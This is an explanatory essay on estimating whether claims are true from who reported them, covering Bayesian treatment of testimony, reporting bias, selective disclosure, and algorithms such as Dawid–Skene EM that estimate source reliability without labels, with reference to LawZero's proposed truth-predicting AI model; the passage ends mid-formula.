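# Inferring whether a claim is true from who said it and on what evidence

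## What does it mean to treat the truth of a claim as something to be inferred?

Courts, historians and ordinary listeners routinely infer whether a claim is true from who said it, and mathematicians have quantified such inferences for more than two hundred years. The inference starts by separating two events, that x is true and that some source S said x. The sentence "the Sun revolves around the Earth" looks the same on the page whether a reader takes it as a fact about the sky or about its writer. We can be certain that someone made a claim even when the claim itself is unknown or false, as when Ptolemy wrote that the Sun circles the Earth. The example comes from *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an essay from LawZero, the institute of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which wants to train an AI model on records of who said what. A person or machine that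 separates the two events can accept every sentence in a library as evidence without believing every sentence, but must then work out how strongly the fact that a source said something counts for or against its truth.

### The terms

One invented example illustrates all the definitions. A county once had a hundred water mills, and a guidebook printed in 1950 gives a few lines on each. The entry for the village of Aldwater includes the claim "the mill burned down".

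A *claim* is a statement about the world that is either true or false, such as "the Aldwater mill burned down". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero's formal paper (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" as examples of strings that have no truth value on their own. Adding a speaker turns each into a claim, because it is either true or false that Yoshua uttered "Hello!". A *report* is the event of a particular source asserting a claim at a particular time and place, such as the guidebook asserting in print in 1950 that the mill burned down. LawZero uses the term *communication act* for a report or any other utterance that the training data record together with its source.

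Whether the mill burned is a *latent variable*, a quantity that we don't observe directly but infer from what it helps to explain. Nobody alive saw what happened to the mill, but a fire would help to explain why the guidebook mentions one. The *prior* is the probability of the claim before considering the evidence. If ten of the county's hundred mills burned, and nothing else sets Aldwater apart, the prior is 0.1. The *posterior* is the probability after taking the guidebook into account, which is about 0.31, as the next part shows.

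*Source reliability* is how a source's reports depend on the truth. Describing it takes two numbers, how often the source asserts a claim when it is true and how often it does so when the claim is false. Suppose the guidebook mentions a fire for 80% of the mills that burned and, because its author trusted some pub stories, for 20% of the mills that did not. The *likelihood ratio* of a report is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4.

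*Provenance* is the record of who made a claim, where, when, and from what earlier source. The guidebook, for example, may have copied a 1932 newspaper column that quoted a miller's grandson. People kept such records long before databases existed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how professional memorizers in the Islamic tradition passed on hadith, reports of what the prophet said and did, for nearly a millennium. A hadith counted as authentic only if every link in its chain of testimony was sound.

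Describing a source's reliability takes two numbers, how often it asserts true claims and how often it asserts false ones, although everyday talk grades sources on a single scale from bad to good. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) show why one scale is not enough in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, using a toy table of film casts. Netflix lists one of the three true cast members of a Harry Potter film and nobody false. A site they call BadSource.com lists two of the three, and also Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. If every listing and omission is counted as right or wrong, both sites are right exactly half of the time. But a name on Netflix's list is much better evidence, because Netflix errs only by leaving people out. On these few entries BadSource.com has a likelihood ratio below one, because it asserts two thirds of the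 true names and the only false one. A single false name is too little data to estimate a rate, however.

### One report, worked through

Bayes' rule says how to combine the prior with the report. Write x for the claim that the mill burned and r for the guidebook's report of it. Then

$$P(x \mid r) = \frac{P(x)\,P(r \mid x)}{P(x)\,P(r \mid x) + P(\text{not } x)\,P(r \mid \text{not } x)} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.18} \approx 0.31.$$

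The calculation is easier to follow as a count of 100 mills. The guidebook reports fires at eight of the ten mills that burned and at eighteen of the ninety that did not, so only 8 of its 26 reported fires happened. Its report of a fire at Aldwater therefore roughly triples the probability that there was one, from 10% to about 31%, but there was still probably no fire.

A learner that takes the text as fact would have recorded 1 for all 26 entries and been wrong about 18 of them. It could not have detected these errors from the wording of the entries.

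A quicker way to get the same figure is to write the prior as odds, 1 to 9, and multiply by the likelihood ratio of 4, which gives odds of 4 to 9. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1 therefore changes nothing, however confident it sounds. A guidebook that told the same fire story about every mill would have that ratio. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With the same likelihood ratio of 4, the probability would be 0.8 if half the county's mills had burned, but only about 0.04 if one in a hundred had.

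A source's failure to mention something is also evidence, but only if the source had occasion to mention it. If the guidebook had described the Aldwater mill without mentioning a fire, the probability would have dropped from 0.1 to about 0.03. Zhao and colleagues apply this condition in their data. If a site lists some of a film's cast but omits a name, they count the omission as a denial, but if the site does not cover the film, they count it as having made no statement.

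Laplace worked through the calculation in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws one number from an urn of a thousand, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that it was 79. If a deceiving witness picks evenly among the 999 numbers that were not drawn, he is unlikely to name 79, so the likelihood ratio is close to 9,000. Although the prior is only one in a thousand, the posterior is 0.9. In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, Laplace poses a second problem, in which the urn holds one white ball and the rest are black, and the witness announces white. With a thousand balls and the same witness, the prior is again one in a thousand, but a deceiver who has seen a black ball can only lie by saying white. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, and the posterior is under 0.01.

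So the worth of a report depends both on how honest its source is and on how the source's false reports would be spread over the things it might have said. Motive matters because it can change that spread. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* has a variant in which the witness stands to gain from announcing the highest number in the urn and, when he deceives, names that number half of the time. If the urn holds a thousand numbers and he deceives one time in ten, Laplace's formula puts the probability that his announcement of the highest number is true below 1/51, compared with 0.9 for the disinterested witness.

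Each further independent report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by another factor. Two witnesses, truthful nine times in ten and seven times in ten, both announce that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred. Laplace finds a probability of 2079/2080 that they are right, provided they have no secret agreement. In modern terms, this condition is *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one witness's report doesn't help us predict the other's. But when witnesses form a chain, each repeating the one before, the testimony adds less with each link, and in the limit the probability falls back to the prior.

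Bengio and colleagues state that a posterior can be wrong when the prior is bad, the data are too few or the model of the world is wrong, so an answer that is honest in their sense may still be false. The rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in the mill example were also only assumed. One can estimate such rates by checking a source against *verified facts*, claims whose truth a measurement or a proof has already settled, such as the mill fires recorded in an insurer's ledger. It is also possible, though harder, to estimate the rates and the truths together from the reports alone.

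### Three targets for training

One could train a machine on the county's texts to predict the next words, a person's true/false label, or the probability that a claim is true. If it predicts words, then after "the mill at Aldwater" it gives "burned down" a probability that matches how often writers continue that way. If it predicts labels, it learns to forecast whether an annotator marked the sentence true or false. If it predicts truth, its answer should be 0.31 on the evidence so far. These outputs are easy to confuse because all are probabilities, but the first is the probability that someone writes a phrase, the second that an annotator marks a sentence true, and the third that the mill burned down. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts language models, which are initially trained to predict the words that follow, with the planned LawZero model, which would take a statement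 such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and return the probability that it is true, 0.05 in the example. Predicting truth has a drawback. The next word is in the text and the annotator provides the label, but for most claims the corpus doesn't provide the correct answer, so the machine can only infer it from the reports.

### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers have argued about the step from "S said that p" to "p" since the eighteenth century. David Hume thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful", as Gelfert (2018) quotes him in *Testimony*. Few philosophers deny that we learn from what others tell us, but they disagree about what entitles us to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the dispute with two people who tell you that your team won last night, a friend you know to be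 a reliable sports reporter and a stranger. Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that you need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, hold that you may believe what people tell you unless you have a reason not to. The philosophers are mostly discussing justification, not probabilities, but in the terms used here, reductionists loosely correspond to people who want evidence for the likelihood ratio before using it, and non-reductionists to people who start by assuming a favorable ratio for an unknown speaker.

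Two objections from that debate also arise in the statistics. The first is that if you check Alice's word against Bill's, you need grounds to trust Bill, and if those come from Carly, you need grounds to trust her, so the checking either goes in a circle or never ends. A machine that has only text faces the same problem. The second is that testimony is not all of one kind. Friends who are excellent authorities on their own taste in music may be poor ones on politics. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by measuring a website's quality separately for each type of information, since a bookseller may be very reliable about authors but quite unreliable about publishers.

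Statisticians came to this circular problem through practical work. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, in which many entries are subject to error. Their model estimates each observer's error rates even when the patient's "true" response is not available. From the 2000s, database researchers met the same problem on the web, where one online bookseller lists all of a book's authors, another only the first, and a third the wrong one. They developed algorithms, known as *truth discovery*, that estimate true values and source reliability together from such conflicting reports. Zhao and colleagues explicitly treat the truth "as a latent random variable".

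LawZero applied the idea to training AI models. In the March 2026 essay, Fornasiere and colleagues propose rewriting the training text so that it attributes claims to their sources. Whether any one of those claims is true then "becomes a latent variable to be inferred from patterns of evidence". This is the inference Laplace made about his witness, but the material is much less tidy. Zhao and colleagues work from rows that name an entity, a value and a source, so their algorithm doesn't need to interpret sentences. Bengio and colleagues want a variable for any statement expressible in natural language, mathematics or code, with the model estimating whether each recorded claim is true. They set out requirements for converting raw text into such records but do not yet offer a finished algorithm.

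## What does a sentence in a corpus tell us, given that someone chose to write it?

The two rates for the guidebook, 0.8 for mills that burned and 0.2 for mills that did not, combine the effects of several steps. Something happened to the mill, and the guidebook's author came across some evidence about it, formed a belief, had an aim in writing, decided that a fire was worth mentioning and chose the words. Each step can fail differently, and how much weight a sentence deserves depends on which step is weak.

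### From the mill to the page

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a standard model from philosophy to describe how people produce text. A person's beliefs about the state of the world and desires about its future lead to an intention to communicate something, which leads to an utterance. A corpus preserves only the utterances, so anyone who learns from it has to infer the beliefs and desires from the utterances, and the state of the world from the beliefs.

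The guidebook's author may be mistaken before he decides what to write, because he heard only a pub story or misread a good record. In that case he is sincere but wrong. He may instead aim to deceive, for instance if he knows that the mill never burned but thinks a fire will sell copies. A novelist who writes that a mill in Aldwater burned down isn't asserting anything about the real one. And an author who knows about the fire may not mention it. As Fornasiere and colleagues point out, people write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, and a model trained directly on their text learns these patterns along with the facts.

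The last step, from meaning to words, causes trouble of its own. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, discuss Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences. From the idiom "when pigs fly" it extracted the claim that pigs may fly. It also extracted the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, which can happen when a program misses the negation in a sentence that denies it. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, put a limit on how well any system can do here. Write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance and C for the context, which includes who is speaking and what came before. Then

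$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The left side is a reader's uncertainty about the meaning given only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the reader also knows the context, and Cheng and Cotterell assume this is usually small. The second term is the uncertainty that the context would remove. They prove that the total uncertainty limits the probability of recovering the intended meaning from the words alone, even for a perfect learner with unlimited text. A record of the speaker and the occasion supplies part of the context C, so provenance can help a reader work out what a sentence claims as well as whether the claim is true.

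The steps also differ in how they affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose the guidebook's author comes to believe in a fire at 80% of the mills that burned and 20% of those that did not, and prints exactly what he believes. The ratio for a printed fire is 4, as before. If he also invents a fire for half of the mills he thinks never burned, he reports fires at 90% of the mills that burned and 60% of those that did not, so the ratio drops to 1.5, although he knows just as much about mills. If he is instead honest but short of space, and leaves out half of the fires he believes in at random, the rates are 40% and 10% and the ratio is still 4. However, an entry without a fire becomes weaker evidence that the mill never burned, as its likelihood ratio rises from 0.25 to about 0.67.

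### The rule behind the report

A source that says only true things can still mislead a reader. Grünwald and Halpern (2003) show in *Updating Probabilities* that a reader who merely adds each true statement to what he knows will often get the probabilities wrong.

Their best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats are behind the others. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows you a goat. If all you learn is "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely. But the host always opens a door that you didn't pick and that hides a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and we can write q for the probability that he opens door 3. Bayes' rule then gives

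$$P(\text{car behind door 1} \mid \text{host opens door 3}) = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

If q is one half, this probability is 1/3, so you should switch. The naive answer of one half is right only if q is 1, meaning the host always opens door 3 when he can. In that case, if he opened door 2, the car would certainly be behind door 3.

The same mistake produces a stranger result in the three-prisoners puzzle. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If A updates naively, he lowers his estimate of his chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. By the same reasoning, he could have lowered it without asking, since either answer would have the same effect.

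Grünwald and Halpern attribute such errors to naive updating, which considers only states of the world. The correct calculation considers each state together with what the source would say in it. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) likewise attributes the errors to "conditioning within the wrong sample space". Naive updating works when the source is equally likely to make the statement in every state of the world in which it is true, a condition statisticians call *coarsening at random*. If a source has just two possible statements, and both may be true at once but need not be, the condition cannot hold for both.

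Worse, readers generally can't test the condition from the statements alone. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that for any frequencies of statements, some distribution satisfies it, though Grünwald and Halpern add that this distribution may give probability zero to states the reader thought possible. The correct calculation also needs a list of everything the source might have said, which readers rarely have. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who is lost somewhere in Red or Blue territory. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular part of it. She could hardly have listed in advance all the messages she might have received, and someone reading an unfamiliar website is in much the same position.

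### One success out of twenty

Drug trials show how much the rule can matter. Suppose a trial succeeds 80% of the time if the drug works (its power) and 5% of the time if the drug does nothing (its false-positive rate). A firm fixes its hypothesis and analysis in advance, runs one such trial and announces a success. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.05, or 16.

Now suppose the firm runs 20 independent trials of the same drug and announces a success if any of them succeeds. If the drug works, at least one success is almost certain. If it does nothing, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The announcement uses the same words, but its likelihood ratio is now 1/0.64, or about 1.6. The table gives this ratio for several numbers of trials, along with the posterior probability that the drug works if the prior is 10%.

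| Trials run | Announcement if the drug works | Announcement if it does nothing | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 52% |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 15% |

The announcement is true in every row. If the firm had instead published all 20 results, the one success and 19 failures would have been overwhelming evidence that the drug does not work, because a working drug would succeed about 16 times.

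Readers usually don't know how many trials a firm ran. Suppose half of all firms run one trial and half run 20. The correct ratio is then only 2.6, well below the average of 16 and 1.6, because the firms with 20 trials produce most of the false announcements. A fairly small number of selective sources can therefore make announcements from careful ones much weaker evidence if the reader can't tell them apart. The problem also arises in machine learning, where *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) lists publishing only successful experiments among the reasons people misjudge what a model can do.

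### Why people write about plane crashes

Firms choose what to announce with profit in mind, but ordinary writers are selective too, mostly without any wish to mislead. Gordon and Van Durme use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, while "was late" appears 369,000 times and "was on time" only 24,000 times. Knext, run on a different collection of texts, extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

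For crashes, they could compare the text with official US figures for 2006. The last column divides one number by the other. This ratio is only a rough guide because the web text also covers other years and countries.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

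A learner that estimated how often things happen from how often they are mentioned would conclude that planes crash more often than motorcycles. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a similar story about Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense. In the story, Cyc concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time.

One partial explanation for reporting bias is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to be as informative as necessary and no more. Writers leave out what readers already know, and they write about what interests people. For example, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) notes that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention color less often for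 objects with one typical color than for objects that come in several.

Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models did better than raw counts on ordinary events that people rarely mention, but overestimated very rare ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* found that the largest models of 2022 had begun to overcome the bias for color, so more capable learners may correct for some of it without help. The bias also affects people to some extent. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about animal colors fit the inadequate information that sighted people put into words.

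Readers who understand why writers leave things out can recover some of what is missing by asking what made a sentence worth writing. Gordon and Van Durme give several examples. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that people in crashes often are. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them, since otherwise nobody would write it.

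Repetition is a weak guide to truth for similar reasons. Knext found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse. The correct claim is more frequent, but the counts are a poor measure of how certain the astronomy is. When people rated 480 of Knext's claims, they found those it had extracted only once less acceptable than those it had extracted more often, but repetitions beyond the second made little difference. Copying can also make repetition misleading, as a later section discusses.

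### What a salesman leaves out

We can't infer anything about whether people breathe from a writer's silence on the subject, but we can suspect that a car's brakes are bad when a salesman doesn't mention them, because he would have mentioned them if they were good. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out when this suspicion is justified. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality and earns more when the buyer purchases more. He can withhold data but cannot falsify them. The buyer can tell when he is withholding something, and takes his motives into account.

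Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer's estimate of quality is never lower than full disclosure would produce, because if it were, the salesman would show him the full data. The estimate cannot be higher either, because a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot overestimate on average. The result holds because the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, so the salesman can do no better than tell him everything.

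Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only k items of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that every other item is no better than the worst one he has heard. This case resembles that of the firm with 20 trials, except that the buyer knows how many items exist. Readers of a drug announcement could reason the same way if they had a complete register of trials.

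The argument weakens when a source might have no evidence to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose research is occasionally inconclusive. He reports good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether a silent seller found bad results or learned nothing. Suppose good and bad products are equally common and research is inconclusive one time in five. A silent seller's product is then good with probability 1/6, compared with zero if research always gave an answer. We don't know whether an author had any evidence about most of what he leaves out of a text, so his silence about it is weak evidence.

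### How far to trust a stranger

All these calculations require us to know the source's habits. For most text we don't know them, so we have to assume something about an author whom nobody has checked. In his *Enquiry*, Hume wrote that our trust in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". He thought that we learn every connection between things from experience, including the connection between what people say and what is true.

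Reid held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when not to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that we are entitled to rely on testimony without first proving it reliable, for the same reason we are entitled to rely on our senses that way. C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could check enough history, medicine and biology firsthand to show that testimony is generally reliable. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* summarizes his conclusion that testimony is an irreducible source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory. Tyler Burge has also defended a default right to believe what others tell us.

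Suppose a new source answers yes-or-no questions and has the same probability of being right whichever answer is true. A strict follower of Hume, with no experience of this source or any like it, might treat every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average is one half, so the source's first answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the follower's belief about the question unchanged. A follower of Reid might start as though the source had already passed eight checks, which raises the average to 0.9 and the ratio to 9.

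Checking a source's answers brings the two ratios closer together. If the source gets 14 of 20 checked answers right, the Humean's ratio rises to 2.1 and the Reidian's falls to 3.3. With 140 right out of 200, the ratios are 2.3 and 2.4. So the dispute hardly matters for a source with a long record of checked answers, but it matters a great deal for an anonymous page whose claims nobody has verified. Much of the web consists of such pages.

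A Humean who has found most people truthful could also start a stranger at 0.9, and the two sides would then use the same number but disagree about what justifies it. Critics object that the Humean demand for checks independent of testimony asks too much. A three-year-old has made no such checks, yet seems justified in believing her parents, and so does a traveler who asks a stranger for directions. The worry about trusting by default is gullibility. The encyclopedia describes a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, in which they seem to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt it, but a ratio of 9 seems reckless because what we know about human honesty may not apply to aliens, so whoever sets a default has to decide which sources it covers.

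Having a right to believe something is also different from assigning it a probability. If a stranger with Reid's ratio of 9 tells us that the Aldwater mill burned, the probability that it did rises from 10% to 50%, which is not enough for belief. A non-reductionist could reply that the low prior is a reason for doubt and so suspends the default. That may well be right, but then the default entitles us to much less than it first seemed to, at least for surprising claims. The arithmetic also doesn't settle whether a hearer's justification rests on an inference, which is much of what the philosophers disagree about.

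### What predicting text teaches about authors

Andreas argues that learning to predict text is enough to lead language models to infer something about the people who wrote it. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone with this belief would think, even though the belief is rare in the training data and presumably false.

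Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles without author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

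The 98% figure is probably about as high as it could be. If each proposition is one token, and A and B are equally large and do not overlap, an author who believes everything will draw all five propositions from the same set in one article out of 16. Even a perfect reader would then mistake him for an A or B author. Authors who believe everything write a third of the articles, so a perfect reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

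Real text shows traces of the same effect. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and found a single unit whose activation predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. Andreas cautions that the experiments are all in English and cover only narrow aspects of what authors believe and want, and that learners often infer the wrong values for hidden variables when they have no supervision. He suggests that even a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

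The encyclopedia also shows why a network can model authors well without being able to tell what is true. Its authors write what they believe, and their beliefs do not depend on the world at all. Every article would be the same if A were true and B false, or the other way round, so a network could imitate each type of author perfectly and have no basis for choosing which to believe. Real authors' beliefs depend partly on what they have seen, so their reports carry some information about the world. How much depends on how reliable each author is, which is not given in the text.

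## How can truth and source reliability be estimated together without labelled facts?

Texts rarely state how reliable their authors are, but a large collection of texts contains indirect evidence of it, because authors who describe the same world tend to agree when they are right. Suppose several guidebooks report which of a county's mills burned, and the insurer's ledger of the fires is lost. We could rate the guidebooks if we knew which mills burned, but to work that out we need to know which guidebooks to trust, so each estimate depends on the other.

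The simplest method is to believe whatever most sources say. Zhao and colleagues object that voting ignores how sources did on other claims, so a site with a long record of errors keeps its full vote. Another method starts with a rough guess about which claims are true, grades each source against that guess, and uses the grades to improve the guess, repeating until the results stop changing. This usually improves on the first guess because we can observe how often sources agree without knowing the truth. Since good sources follow the same facts, they agree with each other more often than bad sources that err independently. The procedure could still, in principle, just confirm its first guess.

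### Fallible observers

Dawid and Skene built the standard model of this kind for patient records. In the version with two possible answers, each claim is true with probability p, and source j asserts a share s_j of the true claims and a share f_j of the false ones. These are the same two rates as the guidebook's 0.8 and 0.2, but here they are unknown. For questions with more than two answers, each source has a *confusion matrix*, a table giving the probability of each answer for each possible truth. The model assumes conditional independence, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as a simplification that has nevertheless proven very useful.

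The algorithm that fits the model is *expectation-maximisation*, or EM, and it alternates between two steps. Let r_ij be 1 if source j asserts claim i and 0 if it denies it. The expectation step takes the current rates as given and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability q_i that each claim is true:

$$q_i = \frac{p\prod_j s_j^{r_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-r_{ij}}}{p\prod_j s_j^{r_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-r_{ij}} + (1-p)\prod_j f_j^{r_{ij}}(1-f_j)^{1-r_{ij}}}.$$

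The maximisation step takes these probabilities as given and recalculates the rates:

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, r_{ij}}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad f_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)\, r_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i,$$

where N is the number of claims. These are ordinary success rates, but with fractional counts. A claim with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a true claim and 0.3 of a false one, so a source that asserts it gets partial credit and partial blame.

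Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure". Each round raises the likelihood, the probability of the observed reports under the estimated rates, until the algorithm converges. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that it often converges to a solution that is better only than those near it, so the starting guess matters. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the computation per round grows only linearly with the numbers of items and annotators.

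### Three sources and no labels

With three sources, we can sometimes skip the iteration and solve for the accuracies directly. Suppose the sources all rule on a large set of claims, half of which are true. Each source is right equally often about true and false claims, and the sources err independently. We have no labels, and all we can count is how often each pair agrees:

| Pair | Agreement rate | Correlation |
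|---|---|---|
| Sources 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Sources 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Sources 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The correlation here is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. Write a₁ for the probability that source 1 is right. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra shows that their correlation is then the product of two terms, one for each source:

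$$(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1) = 0.48, \quad (2a_1-1)(2a_3-1) = 0.32, \quad (2a_2-1)(2a_3-1) = 0.24.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only source 1:

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8, which means source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for source 2 and 70% for source 3. Two sources would not have been enough, because an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as 100% and 74%.

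The square root could also be negative. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but they reverse every verdict. Broelemann and Kasneci (2018), in *Combining Restricted Boltzmann Machines with Neural Networks for Latent Truth Discovery*, call the two solutions optimistic and pessimistic. To choose between them, we have to assume something from outside the data, usually that the sources are better than chance. *Embroid* (2023) states this assumption explicitly, which makes the three accuracies unique.

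In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a system that solves for many sources in groups of three. On fairly simple tasks, it learned the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods, with equal or better results. Its sources include people and short programs, such as one that looks for interviews with Bernie Sanders by searching television captions for his name.

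Expectation-maximization (EM) reaches the same accuracies iteratively. In the table, it starts by treating the majority verdict on every claim as correct, and the number of claims is assumed to be so large that chance doesn't affect the results.

| Stage | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded against the majority | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| After one round of EM | 0.878 | 0.824 | 0.724 |
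| After five rounds | 0.886 | 0.810 | 0.704 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

Grading sources against the majority vote overestimates the accuracy of the two weaker ones, because each source's own vote helps determine the majority. EM corrects most of this error within five rounds, but its estimate for source 1 is still at about 0.898 after 20, so the algorithm converges slowly.

Now suppose source 1 says a claim is true and the other two say it is false. Source 1's report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other two reports divide them by 4 and 2.33, a combined factor of 9.33. The odds are therefore 9 to 9.33, so the claim has a 49% chance of being true, although a majority vote would reject it.

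Splits like this, with source 1 alone on one side, happen for 11% of claims. The weighted method still gives the majority's verdict each time, so both methods get about 90% of verdicts right. Knowing the accuracies helps here by showing which verdicts are close to coin flips. If source 1 were right 95% of the time, its report would outweigh the other two by about two to one and the verdict would change.

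*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives theoretical guarantees for a version of Dawid and Skene's method and describes a more extreme case, in which most workers in a crowd are spammers. Majority voting can then fail to find the truth no matter how many votes are collected, but Dawid and Skene's method still finds it.

In practice, agreement rates have to be estimated from a limited number of claims. With only 100 shared claims, the third pair could easily agree 58% of the time by chance instead of 62%, which would raise Source 1's estimated accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99. With 10,000 claims, chance errors in the agreement rates are about ten times smaller.

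Parisi and colleagues extend the analysis to sources that err differently on true and false claims. They use a source's *balanced accuracy* π, the average of how often it is right about true claims and how often it is right about false ones. If b is the share of true claims minus the share of false ones, the covariance between two sources (how far their answers vary together) is

$$(2\pi_1-1)(2\pi_2-1)(1-b^2).$$

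When half the claims are true, b is zero and the covariances equal the products in the example. If only 10% are true, as with the mill fires, each covariance shrinks to 36% of that value. The shrinkage is the same for every pair, so we can still rank the sources, but to get their accuracies we also need to know what fraction of the claims are true. Parisi and colleagues use the ranking to give EM a better starting guess than the majority vote. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) also reports that EM did better from an estimate of this kind than from a random start.

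### When several answers can be true

A film may have two directors and a book three authors, so a site that names one of them has not denied the others in the way that a witness who names one culprit has. Zhao and colleagues designed their *Latent Truth Model* for such data. It describes how the reports could have arisen, in four steps:

1. Each source gets a rate of asserting false claims, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a distribution over rates between 0 and 1, and its two parameters act like counts of cases already seen.
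2. Each source gets a separate rate of asserting true claims, from another beta distribution. One minus this rate is how often it omits a true claim.
3. Each claim gets a probability of being true, again from a beta distribution, and then a hidden truth value drawn with that probability.
4. Each source that covers the book or film asserts or omits the claim, using its first rate if the claim is false and its second if it is true.

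Inference runs these steps backwards by *Gibbs sampling*, a method that explores the possible combinations of hidden values by redrawing them one at a time. It begins by marking every claim true or false at random. It then takes one claim at a time and redraws its truth value from the source's record on all the other claims, as they currently stand. If k is 1 for true and 0 for false, the probability of drawing k is proportional to

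$$\beta_k \prod_j \frac{n_j(k,r_{ij})+\alpha_{k,r_{ij}}}{n_j(k,0)+n_j(k,1)+\alpha_{k,0}+\alpha_{k,1}}.$$

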